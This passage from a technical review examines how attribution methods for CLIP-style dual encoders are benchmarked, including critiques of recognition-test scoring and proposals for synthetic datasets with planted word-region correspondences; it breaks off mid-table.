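| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | .61 | .43 | .33 | .28 |
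| Grad-ECLIP | .68 | .45 | .33 | .28 |
| Shapley values | .70 | .56 | .46 | .37 |
| Banzhaf values | .64 | .52 | .43 | .35 |
| Integrated Jacobians | .73 | .88 | .89 | .92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | .78 | .78 | .80 | .81 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | .81 | .80 | .81 | .83 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | .83 | .81 | .83 | .85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley version | .83 | .82 | .84 | .86 |

The grid has one clear advantage over a box. If the model recognises a goldfish partly from the surrounding water, credit for the water still counts as correct because it is in the same picture. The answer key is still an assumption about the model, though, and Baniecki and colleagues call it "pseudo ground-truth". They also use recognition to compare models. With four objects, FIxLIP scored .85 on CLIP and .89 on SigLIP-2, both with 32-pixel patches, and they conclude that SigLIP-2 can be explained more faithfully. An equally good explanation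 is that SigLIP-2 distinguishes the four pictures better.

### How much of the first-order deficit comes from the format?

With four objects, Grad-ECLIP scores .28, while every pairwise method scores above .80. Baniecki and colleagues say first-order methods fail this sanity check, but a method that produces a single map for the whole caption had little chance of passing it.

If a method gives every patch a value of zero or more and uses the same map for all n words in the caption, its recognition score can't exceed 1/n. For each word, only the credit inside that word's own picture is correct. The pictures don't overlap, so the correct credit for all n words together is at most the total of one map, while the total credit is n times that. With four objects, every patch belongs to exactly one of the named pictures, so the score is exactly .25 whether the map is excellent or random.

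*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* repeated the test in 2026 with ten classes, only three of them from the original set, and its results fit this prediction. With four objects, GAME and Grad-ECLIP both scored .25 on all four models. With two named objects, on CLIP with 16-pixel patches, GAME scored .46 against a ceiling of .50. About 92 per cent of its credit fell on the two named pictures, compared with 50 per cent for an even spread, but its map could not show which word belonged to which picture.

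Some of the 2025 scores exceed the ceiling. The reason is uncertain because Baniecki and colleagues don't explain, even in their appendix on the metric, how they converted single maps into pair values. They say only that the pair terms of a first-order method are zero, which, taken literally, would make recognition zero divided by zero.

Negative credit probably explains the scores of Shapley and Banzhaf values. If a shared map contains negative values, each one counts as correct for the three words that don't match its picture. With four objects, recognition is then .25 plus half the share of credit that is negative. Shapley values would score .37 if about 24 per cent of their credit was negative, and Banzhaf values would score .35 if about 20 per cent was.

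GAME and Grad-ECLIP set negative values to zero, so negative values cannot explain their scores of .28. The conversion may have multiplied each patch's value by the word's value from the text map. If both maps gave 40 per cent of their credit to one object and 20 per cent to each of the other three, the product would score .4² + 3 × .2² = .28. The patch layout may also have raised the scores. CLIP with 32-pixel patches has a 7 × 7 grid, so patches in the middle row and column overlap more than one picture, and counting them as correct for each picture would raise the score. With 16-pixel patches, where the grid divides evenly, GAME and Grad-ECLIP scored .27 and .26, closer to the ceiling.

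A fairer test would give first-order methods a separate map for each word. Neither study reports one, but the one-object column gives a good estimate, because its captions are single words and each of the ten classes is used in turn. Four one-word maps, scaled to the same total and combined into a table, should score roughly .68 with Grad-ECLIP and .61 with GAME. Those scores would close more than half of the gap to every pairwise method in the results table. On MetaCLIP-2, the one-word scores are .76 and .84, while FIxLIP scores .75 with four objects.

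First-order methods score lower on this test mostly because a single map is used for several words. A gap remains on CLIP, and some of it comes from how the metric treats negative values.

### What the grid score rewards

Both studies give .25 as the score of a random method, which holds if the values are never negative. If the signs are random too, the expected score is .5, because on average half of the credit on right pairs is positive and half of the credit on wrong pairs is negative. With a grid of four pictures, a table with the same negative number in every cell would score .75, because three-quarters of the pairs are wrong.

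Subtracting a constant can therefore change the recognition score without changing which links are strongest. Suppose each word has a credit of 1 with its own picture and 0.2 with each of the other three. The recognition score is 1/1.6, or about .63. Subtracting 0.3 from every credit leaves 0.7 for the right picture and −0.1 for each of the others, which raises the score to 1.

This matters for the 2026 results on meta-attributions, which recompute an image map with different words removed. The scores with four objects were:

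| Method | CLIP, 16-pixel patches | MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 large, 16-pixel patches | SigLIP-2 base, 32-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| Meta-attribution of GAME | .90 | .86 | .80 | .82 |
| Grad-ECLIP | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |
| Meta-attribution of Grad-ECLIP | .84 | .80 | .87 | .91 |
| MaskCLIP | .25 | – | .31 | .29 |
| Meta-attribution of MaskCLIP | .89 | – | .86 | .91 |
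| Integrated Jacobians | .86 | .86 | .48 | .46 |
| FIxLIP | .79 | .75 | .80 | .88 |

(On SigLIP-2, the MaskCLIP map consists of cosine similarities that can be negative, which explains how it can exceed .25.)

Meta-attributions match or beat the other pairwise methods on most of these models, and *Metagame* reports that they take much less time. But some of the improvement is unrelated to pairing. On CLIP with only one named object, MaskCLIP's score rose from .30 to .86, even though there were no pairings to recover. With one word, the meta-attribution is the map for that word minus the map for an empty caption. MaskCLIP gives every patch some similarity to any text. The subtraction removes this shared part, so the wrong pictures can get negative values. The resulting map may well be better, but the improvement came from choosing a baseline caption, and anyone using one-word maps could do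 the same subtraction.

Integrated Jacobians did much worse on SigLIP-2 than on the CLIP models. Their scores of .46 and .48 are close to what random signs would produce, and with one object they scored .51 on the base model, compared with .87 for FIxLIP. *Metagame* had to adapt the method to SigLIP-2, which combines its patches with a final attention layer instead of using an extra vector for the whole image. The low scores could come from that adaptation, from the choice of hidden layer, or from something about the model that makes averaged slopes unreliable. Until the cause is known, the high scores on CLIP can't be assumed to hold for other dual encoders.

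### Why the ranking reverses

Baniecki and colleagues also ran an insertion and deletion test, which hides patches and tokens together. Integrated Jacobians did poorly on this test with the same CLIP model where they had led the grid test. For every possible number of visible patches and tokens, the test uses each explanation to find the subsets with the highest and lowest predicted scores, and the model then scores both. The result is the area between the two curves of model scores, which is zero for a random method and larger for a better one.

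The test used the 1,000 COCO pairs to which the model gave the highest similarity scores. FIxLIP did best. It could identify patches and tokens whose removal raised the score, which the gradient methods mostly failed to do. FIxLIP worked better with p = 0.7 when less than half of the input was missing, and with p = 0.3 when more than half was missing.

Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians fail because they estimate only the effects of patch-token pairs, leaving out those of single patches, single tokens, and pairs of two patches or two tokens. They think this specialisation also explains the slightly higher scores on the grids.

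An invented example shows how both results can be right. Suppose one patch raises the similarity score by 0.3 with any text, even padding, and another raises it by 0.2 only when "red" is present. A correct pair table gives the first patch zero in every cell and the second patch 0.2 with "red". If "red" belongs to the second patch, the table gets a perfect result on the recognition test. But a deletion test that follows the table removes the second patch first, even though removing the first would lower the similarity score more. The table does worse on this test because it leaves out the first patch's effect, which doesn't belong to any pair.

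This also helps explain why integrated Jacobians did best in the earlier deletion test. That test kept the caption whole, so their row sums left out only what each patch adds to the score of padding text. When tokens are removed too, the method has to predict scores for captions of every length, and the missing terms matter more. The earlier test also didn't include FIxLIP.

FIxLIP has a further advantage in the joint test because its terms are fitted to the scores of masked inputs, and the test measures how well they predict such scores. Hidden patches are also the same average colour in fitting and testing, whereas integrated Jacobians measure credit relative to black. A related test shows the effect of fitting more clearly. Baniecki and colleagues drew 1,000 random masks for each of 1,000 pairs and calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and each explanation's predictions.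 Methods not based on masking reached only about 0.5. Among the Banzhaf versions of FIxLIP, each did best on masks drawn with its own value of p.

The joint test is still a valid way to choose a method for predicting how a model will respond when parts of the input are missing. But its results are only weak evidence for or against a pair table as a record of which word matched which region. The evidence for the reversal also comes from a single model, because the memory limit on longer captions led Baniecki and colleagues to leave integrated Jacobians out of the joint test on CLIP with 16-pixel patches.

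### Comparison with human gaze

*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* compares integrated Jacobians with human gaze instead of bounding boxes. It uses the materials from an eye-tracking experiment that Altmann and Kamide published in 1999, in which participants looked at a scene while listening to a sentence. When participants heard "the boy will eat", they tended to look at the cake before the speaker mentioned it. They showed no such preference when the verb was "move", which suited all the objects in the scene.

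The study used 18 pictures with two sentences each. For four CLIP models, it calculated how much more credit the target object received than the average of the other objects. At the verb and the following "the", this preference was larger for verbs like "eat" than for verbs like "move" in all four models, by 0.23 to 0.32 on a scale where all the credit in the picture adds up to one (p-values from 0.002 to 0.011). At the noun, the difference between the verbs was not significant in any of the models.

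The human results also imply that the difference should be smaller at the noun than at the verb. In separate analyses of the four models, the estimated difference shrank in all of them, but the change was significant in only one (p = 0.014). With 18 pictures, the study could have lacked the statistical power to detect it in the others.

Both sentences go with the same picture, so a method that only highlighted conspicuous objects would give the same answer for "eat" and "move". A comparison using only CLIP's text tower, which matched the sentence with written names of the objects, found almost no difference between the verbs (0.007, though on a compressed scale). The difference in attributions must therefore reflect some connection between the verb and the picture, such as "eat" often appearing in captions of photographs with food.

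But agreement with human gaze tests whether an attribution is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a CLIP model ignored verbs, a faithful attribution would fail to match the participants' gaze, while an unfaithful one could match it by accident. The study also compared several ways of rescaling the attributions and used the one that worked best, which tends to make the match look stronger than it would on new pictures. It tested no other attribution method. Grad-ECLIP maps for "the boy will" and "the boy will eat" would show whether the effect requires a pairwise method.

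## How can word-region correspondences be planted in synthetic data?

To plant links between words and regions, a program can generate the picture and its caption from the same list. If the list contains a red square in the top-left patch, the program draws the square there, writes "red square" in the caption, and records that both words refer to that patch. Nobody has to annotate the picture afterwards. The full recipe has five steps:

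1. Choose some visual concepts, such as colours and shapes, and give each its own word.
2. Make up a scene by picking objects at random and a patch for each one.
3. Draw each object entirely inside its patch.
4. Write the caption from the same list of objects.
5. Store the planted map as a table with a row for each patch and a column for each token. Enter 1 where the token refers to the object in that patch and 0 everywhere else.

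If an object crossed a patch border, it would be unclear how to divide its credit between two rows. Words that split into several tokens would cause the same problem for columns, but a small model can avoid this by using a vocabulary with one token per word.

### A small dataset in full

The following dataset is an illustration, not a published benchmark.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Image | 64 × 64 pixels, mid-grey background, 4 × 4 grid of 16-pixel patches |
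| Shapes | Square, circle, triangle, cross |
| Colours | Red, blue, green, yellow |
| Scene | Two objects in different patches, with different colours and different shapes |
| Caption | "Red square, blue circle", with the two objects in random order |
| Vocabulary | The eight concept words, the comma, an end-of-caption marker and padding |

There are six ways to choose two colours and six to choose two shapes, which gives 36 sets of four words. Each set fits two scenes. For example, "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" fit a red square with a blue circle or a red circle with a blue square. Two objects can occupy the 16 patches in 16 × 15 = 240 ways, so there are 36 × 2 × 240 = 17,280 pictures. Two possible word orders bring the total to 34,560 image-caption pairs. Holding out six word sets for testing leaves 28,800 pairs for training. If those six include each pair of colours once and each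 pair of shapes once, all the colours and shapes remain equally common.

Each planted map has 16 × 5 = 80 cells, and four of them contain a 1. The comma's column is all zeros, so it provides a simple check for false links.

Pictures of the same two objects in different patches share their captions, so if two of them were in the same batch, contrastive training would treat a correct caption as a wrong answer. Each batch should therefore contain one pair from each of the 30 training word sets. A simple solution then works, in which each tower counts how often each concept occurs. The right caption has a cosine similarity of 1 and the best wrong one 0.75 (our own calculation). Before scaling to length one, the patch-token products of this solution are exactly the planted map. Training may find a different solution.

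A suitable model has a two-layer vision transformer and a two-layer text transformer, both with 64-dimensional vectors and four attention heads. Each transformer outputs a 32-dimensional embedding. The model has about 250,000 weights, so researchers can train it many times from different random starts.

The small size also removes sampling error from the masking methods. With 16 patches and five tokens, there are 2²¹ possible masks, the same as the number of scores that Baniecki and colleagues sample for a single explanation. Because the two towers encode images and captions separately, encoding 65,536 masked images and 32 masked captions is enough to score every combination. Researchers can therefore calculate FIxLIP's pair terms exactly and measure the error in the sampled estimates.

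Because the background is plain, a patch of background grey can serve as both the baseline and the filler for hidden patches. Deleting an object then leaves an ordinary one-object picture, and adding all 256 such pictures to the training data would keep these inputs within the training distribution. Adding captions with a word left out would do the same for the text tower, although some of these captions would fit several pictures in a batch.

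### Swapped pairings

A model can match captions to images in the basic dataset without representing which colour belongs to which shape. To test whether it represents these pairings, researchers can put two scenes whose captions use the same words in the same batch, such as "red square, blue circle" and "red circle, blue square". A text tower that only adds up word vectors gives both captions the same embedding, so the model can't match them to their scenes better than chance.

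CLIP often fails at this kind of task. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a blue scooter in front of a green vintage car, and CLIP scores "blue vintage car" higher than "green vintage car" for this image. A faithful attribution of that score might well link "blue" to the wrong object.

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained transformer dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes of one or two objects to find out whether such models can learn which concepts belong together. They did not test attribution. The models recognised individual concepts in new objects even when the training data contained few combinations of concepts, but they recognised the objects themselves only when it contained enough.

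Their two definitions are useful checks to run before attribution. A model recognises concepts if it scores every colour and shape in the picture above every absent one, and it recognises objects if it does the same for coloured shapes. A model that passes only the first check could still compute the planted map, because counting concepts is enough for that.

The planted map is harder to apply to a model that passes both checks. Uselis and colleagues found that the models that generalised combined concepts by something like multiplication, so that "red" and "square" act together. Suppose the text tower has a coordinate for each coloured shape, the "red square" coordinate is 1 only if both words are present, and the image tower counts the same coloured shapes. The running scene then scores 2. The pair-deletion score gives each of the four correct links 1, for a total of 4, while integrated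 Jacobians give each one 0.5 (our own calculation). Both methods find the right patches. Researchers should also store a map with one column per phrase, to avoid penalising either method for how it divides a joint effect.

### Repeated objects

If a picture contains two red squares, the planted map links "red" to both patches. But if pictures with one and two red squares are both captioned "red square", the image tower only needs to detect that at least one is present, so the pair-deletion score can miss both links. If the picture with two squares is instead captioned "red square, red square" and both pictures appear in the same batch, the tower has to tell one square from two.

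In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) made counting part of the task for an ordinary image model. Their pictures contain circles, squares and crosses, with at most two of each and no overlaps. In one version, the label is a weighted sum of the normalised counts, with weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. This plants the size of each shape's contribution as well as its position, but only for single-input relevance. Captions could similarly vary the strength of word-region links, for example by mentioning squares more reliably than circles, but contrastive training would not fix those strengths as directly as a numerical label does.

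When objects share only a colour, the correct links depend on whether each word is mapped to the object it refers to or to every region that matches its concept. In "red square, red circle", the first "red" refers only to the square, but a model that counts concepts matches each "red" with both patches. The basic dataset avoids this ambiguity by never repeating a colour or shape. In a dataset that does repeat them, researchers need to decide beforehand which mapping they are testing.

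### Words without objects and objects without words

Some words should have no links. Filler added to captions at random, such as "nice", gives the model nothing to learn, so its attributions should be close to zero. Words for an absent object should also have no links, but the model has learned what they mean. If a caption includes "green triangle" and the picture has none, any positive credit for those words is a false link according to the map. Negative credit could correctly reflect a mismatch penalty, so such captions are more useful for testing a trained model than for training it.

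Unnamed objects test for the opposite error. A purple star that appears in images at random and is never mentioned in a caption should have an empty row, but a method that highlights conspicuous objects would give it credit.

Unnamed objects also prevent a model from inferring circles by elimination. Every picture in the basic dataset has two different shapes, so a model that ignores circles entirely can still infer that one is present when it finds only one square, triangle or cross. This inference fails when the pictures include many kinds of unnamed shape, because the other object could be one of those.

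*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) similarly controlled how much captions leave out. Its dataset, Multi-modal Attributes and Digits, pairs captions with images of handwritten digits that have adjustable features. The study used it to examine two effects of the difference in information between images and captions: image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions, and models tend to recognise objects better than their attributes. The study did not evaluate attribution maps.

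### Backgrounds and co-occurrence

Random backgrounds test whether a method can separate an object from clutter, provided the background gives no clue to the caption. The *Where's Waldo?* pictures of Domeniconi and colleagues meet this condition, and their training and test backgrounds also differ. Each picture has one mask, so the dataset plants relevance within a single input, not pairs of words and regions. Domeniconi and colleagues used the masks mainly to find out which evaluation metrics agree with a known answer.

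The correct mask can be debatable even for a simple shape. The dataset's classes include filled and empty versions of each shape, and an empty circle differs from a filled one only in its interior. The background visible inside the circle therefore helps distinguish the class, but scoring against a mask of the outline alone would count attribution there as an error.

*XAI-Units* compares balanced backgrounds, where every shape appears equally often on every background, with imbalanced ones that give clues to the shape. It trained a convolutional network, which builds up its view of a picture from small neighbourhoods, and a vision transformer on each. These are the shares of credit that fell inside the shape:

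| Method | Convolutional, balanced | Convolutional, imbalanced | Transformer, balanced | Transformer, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 96% | 50% | 71% | 58% |
| Integrated gradients | 95% | 53% | 68% | 49% |

The lower shares for imbalanced backgrounds are probably correct, because those models had a reason to use the background. The gap between the two networks on balanced backgrounds matters more for CLIP, whose image tower is often a vision transformer. *XAI-Units* suggests that attention lets a transformer draw on any patch, near the shape or not. Neither network had fully learned the task (average accuracy was 86 per cent for the convolutional network and 82 per cent for the transformer), so some of the credit outside the shape may correctly reflect what the models used. These image tests also plant relevance in a single input.

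A dataset with planted word-region correspondences should include plain and cluttered versions of the same scenes. Cluttered images have no natural blank patch to put in place of hidden patches, so an attribution method's poor result on them could come from the filler used instead. If the method succeeds on the plain versions, the clutter or the filler is the likely cause.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut. In the basic dataset, the other object in a picture with a red square is a blue circle in one case out of nine. Raising that share makes the circle better evidence for the words "red square". If the two objects always appear together, the model cannot learn from the data which phrase belongs to which patch, and the planted map is no longer a fair standard for judging the attributions. Training models at several shares between these extremes would show whether the attributions change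 as the shortcut becomes more useful.

The model could also match words to regions by their order if the caption always named the left object first. PUG:SPAR, an image dataset that shows pairs of animals with controlled attributes, had a positional bias. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) introduced a version without that bias to test whether CLIP connects attributes with the right objects. In the small dataset, random patches and random caption order prevent this problem.

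### Towers with weights set by hand

Setting the weights by hand removes any doubt about whether the model uses the planted links. For the small dataset, the towers could work as follows:

1. In each patch, the image tower has 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A unit outputs 1 for its own shape and 0 for the other 15 and for a blank patch.
2. The tower adds the four red units to get a "red" coordinate, and does the same for the other colours and the shapes. It then adds up these eight coordinates over all patches.
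3. The text tower looks up each word in a table that puts a 1 in that word's coordinate, and adds up the results. The comma and the padding contribute zeros.

For the running scene, the raw dot product is 4, the sum of the four planted links. Changing the lookup table changes the links. If "red" also has −0.5 in the "blue" coordinate, every blue patch gets a link of −0.5 with "red". This change would test whether a method recovers mismatch penalties.

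Because these towers are additive, a pairwise method that fails on them probably has faulty code or unsuitable settings. Harder tests need interactions, such as an image tower that detects whether any red patch is present instead of counting red patches, or a text tower that multiplies "red" by "square". Researchers could also add an attention step that mixes the patches in known proportions, which would let them measure the error from overlaying hidden-layer values on the picture.

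*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets the weights of image classifiers by hand and, like *XAI-Units*, doesn't rely on synthetic data alone. In one of its tests, a trained network reached 100 per cent training accuracy while using the planted objects at the edge of the picture and ignoring the one in the centre. The main hand-set network has 17 layers and finds the colour that covers the most pixels. Its planted relevance is for single inputs, including negative contributions from competing colours, and not for pairs of inputs.

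They counted a method as failing if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.5 against the known pixels. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255. This supports using the background colour as the baseline in the small dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a test can disprove, but not prove, that a method works on every model.

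They also built a version of the network that responds unpredictably to colours outside the planned set, as a trained network might respond to unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods with the insertion test. The rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.42 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the unpredictable one. For the deletion test, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. A hand-set dual encoder that responds unpredictably in the same way would show how much unfamiliar inputs disturb the masking methods.

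Hand-set networks can differ from trained ones in ways that affect the results. *AttributionLab*'s colour detector outputs 1 for an exact match and 0 if any colour value is off by one. Its output therefore stays at 0 along the line from the background colour to orange (255, 127, 0) until the last 0.3 per cent (our calculation). Integrated gradients with 50 steps, sampled at the middle of each step, would miss that stretch and give an orange pixel no credit. Detectors that respond more gradually would make a fairer test.

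*XAI-Units* found a similar problem with features that cancel each other. The average squared error of integrated gradients was 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on a trained one, even though the trained network had learned the task imperfectly. *XAI-Units* proposes that cancellation in the hand-set network pushes the gradients to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units. Sampled Shapley values, which don't use gradients, had similar errors on both networks (0.055 and 0.068).

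Another *XAI-Units* test plants an interaction in which a category's value determines which of two weights each continuous feature has. The answer key still has one number per feature. On the hand-set network, integrated gradients matched the key exactly, while Shapley values had an error of 0.073. The network was exact, so it can't have caused the error. The Shapley calculation probably assigned the category part of the joint effect that the key assigns to the continuous feature. A pairwise key would avoid some of this error because it has a separate entry for the joint effect.

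### Published datasets that change or generate captions

*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) edits the captions of real photographs instead of drawing new pictures. Its method, the tempered information bottleneck, learns which features it can replace with noise and gives less weight to image-caption pairs that seem unreliable. To test the method, Huang, Liu and Jiao made two altered versions of each caption. The first leaves out one to three parts, such as an object or an action, and the second replaces a part with another of the same kind.

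They then measured the overlap between each method's image map and the object's true outline. The overlap score is the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together, as a percentage:

| Method | Original caption | Words left out | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 12.8 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 13.5 | 11.2 | 8.3 |
| FIxLIP | 13.8 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| Tempered information bottleneck | 16.3 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

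Huang and colleagues interpret their method's higher scores as robustness to bad captions. But if the caption no longer mentions the object, a faithful map may not cover it, so a lower score could be correct. Some captions may also still be correct, because the procedure allows synonyms as replacements and, in the published pseudocode, leaves a share of the captions unchanged.

The benchmark makes known changes to the captions but doesn't specify which words match which image patches. It tests one image map at a time, even for FIxLIP, so it measures single-input relevance. Its editing method would still be useful with synthetic images, where the planted correspondences would show which word-patch links each edit should remove.

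Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2023) planted word-region pairs in DocMNIST, a dataset built from handwritten digits. They used it in *ViLLA* to study how well models like CLIP learn links between regions and words. Each picture is a 3 × 3 grid of 28-pixel-wide regions. A program assigns digits, shapes, colours and sizes to the regions from a list of 20 attributes, then fills templates such as "The image shows a six." An attribute can appear in several regions, and the user sets the average number of region-attribute links per picture.

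Varma and colleagues trained a dual encoder on six versions of the dataset, which averaged from 5 to 29.4 links per picture. They tested whether it could find the region for a given attribute and the attribute for a given region, but did not test attribution maps. From the simplest version to the most complex, performance fell by 36.9 per cent on the first task and 20.5 per cent on the second. They kept the total number of attributes the same across versions, so the more complex ones had fewer pictures, which may explain part of the fall. Still, the result is a reason to start with only a few objects per picture.

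DocMNIST would need little change to serve as a planted-map test, because the program that assigns attributes to regions already contains the information needed for the map. Varma and colleagues started from CLIP's weights, kept the text tower fixed, and used a convolutional image tower. Training both towers from scratch instead would remove what CLIP had learned from the internet. Replacing the convolutional tower with a vision transformer that uses 28-pixel patches would make each region exactly one patch.

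## When is the planted map also what the model computes?

A planted map is true of the data, because the same program drew the red square and wrote "red" in the caption, but it may not describe what a model trained on those data computes. A dual encoder is trained to match whole pictures with whole captions, and it may do this using word-region links that differ from the planted ones. If an attribution disagrees with the map, the cause could therefore be either the attribution method or the model, an ambiguity that *XAI-Units* calls the blame problem.

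### Explaining the function and explaining the fitted model

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* separates the planted map from what the model computes by running each test on the true function and again on fitted models. It uses tabular data rather than images, but the pair scores it compares are closely related to the masking methods for CLIP. One is the pair-deletion score, with deleted values replaced by values from randomly chosen data rows instead of a blank, and another is a Shapley interaction.

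The main benchmark has eight features and functions such as x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, in which only x₃ and x₄ interact. The fitted models learn from 3,000 noisy examples. They are a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and a small neural network. If a function has k interacting pairs, the test measures what share of a method's k highest-ranked pairs really interact:

| Model explained | Pair deletion | Shapley interaction |
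|---|---|---|
| True function | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Neural network | 0.856 | 0.948 |

Both methods are almost perfect on the true function, so the errors in the lower rows arise only with fitted models. But the fitted models may not cause all of these errors, because on the same neural network pair deletion loses 14 points and the Shapley interaction only five. The study attributes most of the difference to sampling noise in functions with several weak interactions. Alternatively, the network may have small local quirks, which pair deletion measures correctly and the Shapley interaction averages away. Repeating the test with more background rows would help to decide between these explanations, because more samples would reduce the noise but not the quirks.

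The fitted models contain some interactions that the data lack. When the methods are applied to a purely additive function, they find no interactions, but in the random forest fitted to it they find pairwise interactions of 4 to 7 per cent of the output's standard deviation. One of these methods computes its values exactly from the trees, so sampling noise can't explain its result. A method that reports such a pair describes the forest correctly, even though the interaction is absent from the data.

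According to *XAI-Units*, the toolkit OpenXAI generates synthetic data with answers that provably hold for the most accurate possible model but are not guaranteed to hold for an imperfect one. For a dual encoder, even the most accurate possible model may not use the planted links, because several models with different links can be equally accurate.

### Concepts that always appear together

Suppose that red squares and blue circles always appear together in the training pictures, and "red" and "blue" always appear together in the captions. Here are four additive models that would be equally good on those data (this example and the other small models below are our own calculations):

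| Model | Square with "red" | Square with "blue" | Circle with "red" | Circle with "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-sided | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models can produce the same embedding, (1, 1), for the whole picture and the whole caption. In the even model, each object and each word contributes (0.5, 0.5). In the one-sided model, the square and "red" contribute (1, 1) each, while the circle and "blue" contribute nothing. The training loss depends only on the complete embeddings, so it is the same for all four models, with or without scaling to length one. It would still be the same with more pictures of the same kind.

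Training may favour the wrong table. If the image tower stores one vector per object and adds them up, the vectors for the square and the circle receive identical updates at every step, because the two objects always appear together. The difference between the vectors therefore stays at its random starting value. The same is true of the two words. If the starting values are small, the model ends up close to the even table. A faithful attribution would then give about 0.5 to every pair, and a comparison with the planted map would count half of that credit as wrong.

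Real towers share weights between objects, so one object may be easier to learn than the other, which would push the model towards the one-sided table. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* found a similar effect when it made x₂ a near-copy of x₁. The fitted models relied mainly on one of the two features, and for XGBoost the study's method labelled x₂ inactive in 72 per cent of cases. That label probably described the model correctly, even though x₂ carried nearly all the information in x₁.

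Checking that an attribution adds up to the score can't detect the problem, because all four tables add up to 2. The same is true for the exact version of integrated Jacobians from Möller and colleagues. That version also requires fine-tuning, which may change the links the model uses, so researchers would have to test them again.

A picture of the red square alone does distinguish the models. Against the caption "red", it scores 1 in the planted model, 0 in the swapped one, 0.5 in the even one and 2 in the one-sided one. The models could differ on this picture because none like it occurred in training. For the planted table to be the best solution, the training data must include pictures and captions in which the concepts appear separately. Moeller and colleagues similarly suggest adding training examples for CLIP, possibly synthetic, that target objects it tends to confuse because they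 usually appear together.

### Negative credit from cosine scaling

Even a model that learns exactly the planted links may not reproduce the planted map once it scales its embeddings to length one. Take the planted model above, where the square and "red" contribute (1, 0) each, and the circle and "blue" contribute (0, 1) each. The full picture and caption have a cosine similarity of 1. Removing either object or either word lowers it to 0.707. If we remove the square and "red", the circle and "blue" remain, and they match perfectly, with a score of 1. If we remove the square and "blue", the circle and "red" remain, and they score 0. The pair-deletion scores are therefore

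- square with "red": 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 1 = 0.586
- square with "blue": 1 − 0.707 − 0.707 + 0 = −0.414

and the circle's two scores mirror these. The map has a 0 for the square and "blue", and their vectors have a dot product of 0, so the model has learned no penalty for this mismatch. The negative value comes from the scaling. An embedding of fixed length has to share that length between the objects, so adding a red square leaves less of it for the blue circle, and the picture matches "blue" less well.

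A picture of a blue circle alone scores higher against "blue" than a picture that also has a red square, and a method that assigns −0.414 to each wrong pair describes the cosine score correctly. With more objects, each wrong pair gets a smaller negative value, but there are more wrong pairs. For ten matched objects and words, each wrong pair gets only −0.008, but the negative values add up to −0.76, compared with −0.83 for two objects and words.

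In the small dataset from the previous section, the concept-counting solution has the same problem. Under cosine scaling, its correct pairs get 0.24 and its wrong pairs −0.16. Researchers can either attribute the raw dot product and keep the zeros in the map, or attribute the cosine and recalculate the answers. Zhang and colleagues took an approach equivalent to the second for their hand-set image classifier. Its network counts the pixels of each colour separately, but a softmax then turns the counts into competing probabilities, so they treat pixels of the other colours as negative contributions to the target colour.

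Scaling may also explain some of the negative credit in CLIP, which Moeller and colleagues took as a sign that the model penalises mismatches. They don't say whether they scaled the embeddings before computing the attributions. Their formula for the score is a plain dot product, and they describe dual encoders as using either that or cosine similarity. But in an appendix they write the cosine similarity of two embeddings as a plain product, which is correct only for embeddings of length one and so suggests that they did scale them.

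They used integrated Jacobians, not pair deletion, so the example needs a baseline. Suppose the black image and the padding text have embeddings of length one, in directions that match nothing else, and the objects and words add their vectors to these before scaling. The table below also covers two concepts that resemble each other, with a cosine of 0.5 between their vectors:

| | Unrelated: right pairs | Unrelated: wrong pairs | Similar: right pairs | Similar: wrong pairs |
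|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dot product, either method | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine, pair deletion without baseline vectors | 0.59 | −0.41 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| Cosine, integrated Jacobians | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

With cosine scaling, integrated Jacobians give wrong pairs negative credit when the concepts are unrelated and slightly positive credit when they are similar. Moeller and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CLIP. Credit between a word and an object it didn't describe was usually negative, but it was often positive in scenes such as kitchens, bathrooms and tennis courts, where the same objects tend to appear together. As the previous example showed, training can give such concepts similar vectors.

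So the published signs could arise without a learned penalty, though they don't rule one out. Contrastive training might well push the vectors of mismatched concepts in opposing directions, which would produce negative products even without scaling. Repeating the analysis on the raw dot product would show how much of the negative credit depends on scaling. The attribution method can also get signs wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often confused positive and negative contributions.

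### Words that work together

Planted maps have a separate column for each word, but a text tower may use two words as a unit. Suppose a picture shows a red cube in one patch, and the caption is "red cube". The image tower outputs 1 if the cube is there. The table compares three text towers that all give the full caption a score of 1:

| Text tower | "Red" alone | "Cube" alone | Pair deletion, each word | FIxLIP with p = 0.7, each word | Integrated Jacobians, each word |
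|---|---|---|---|---|---|
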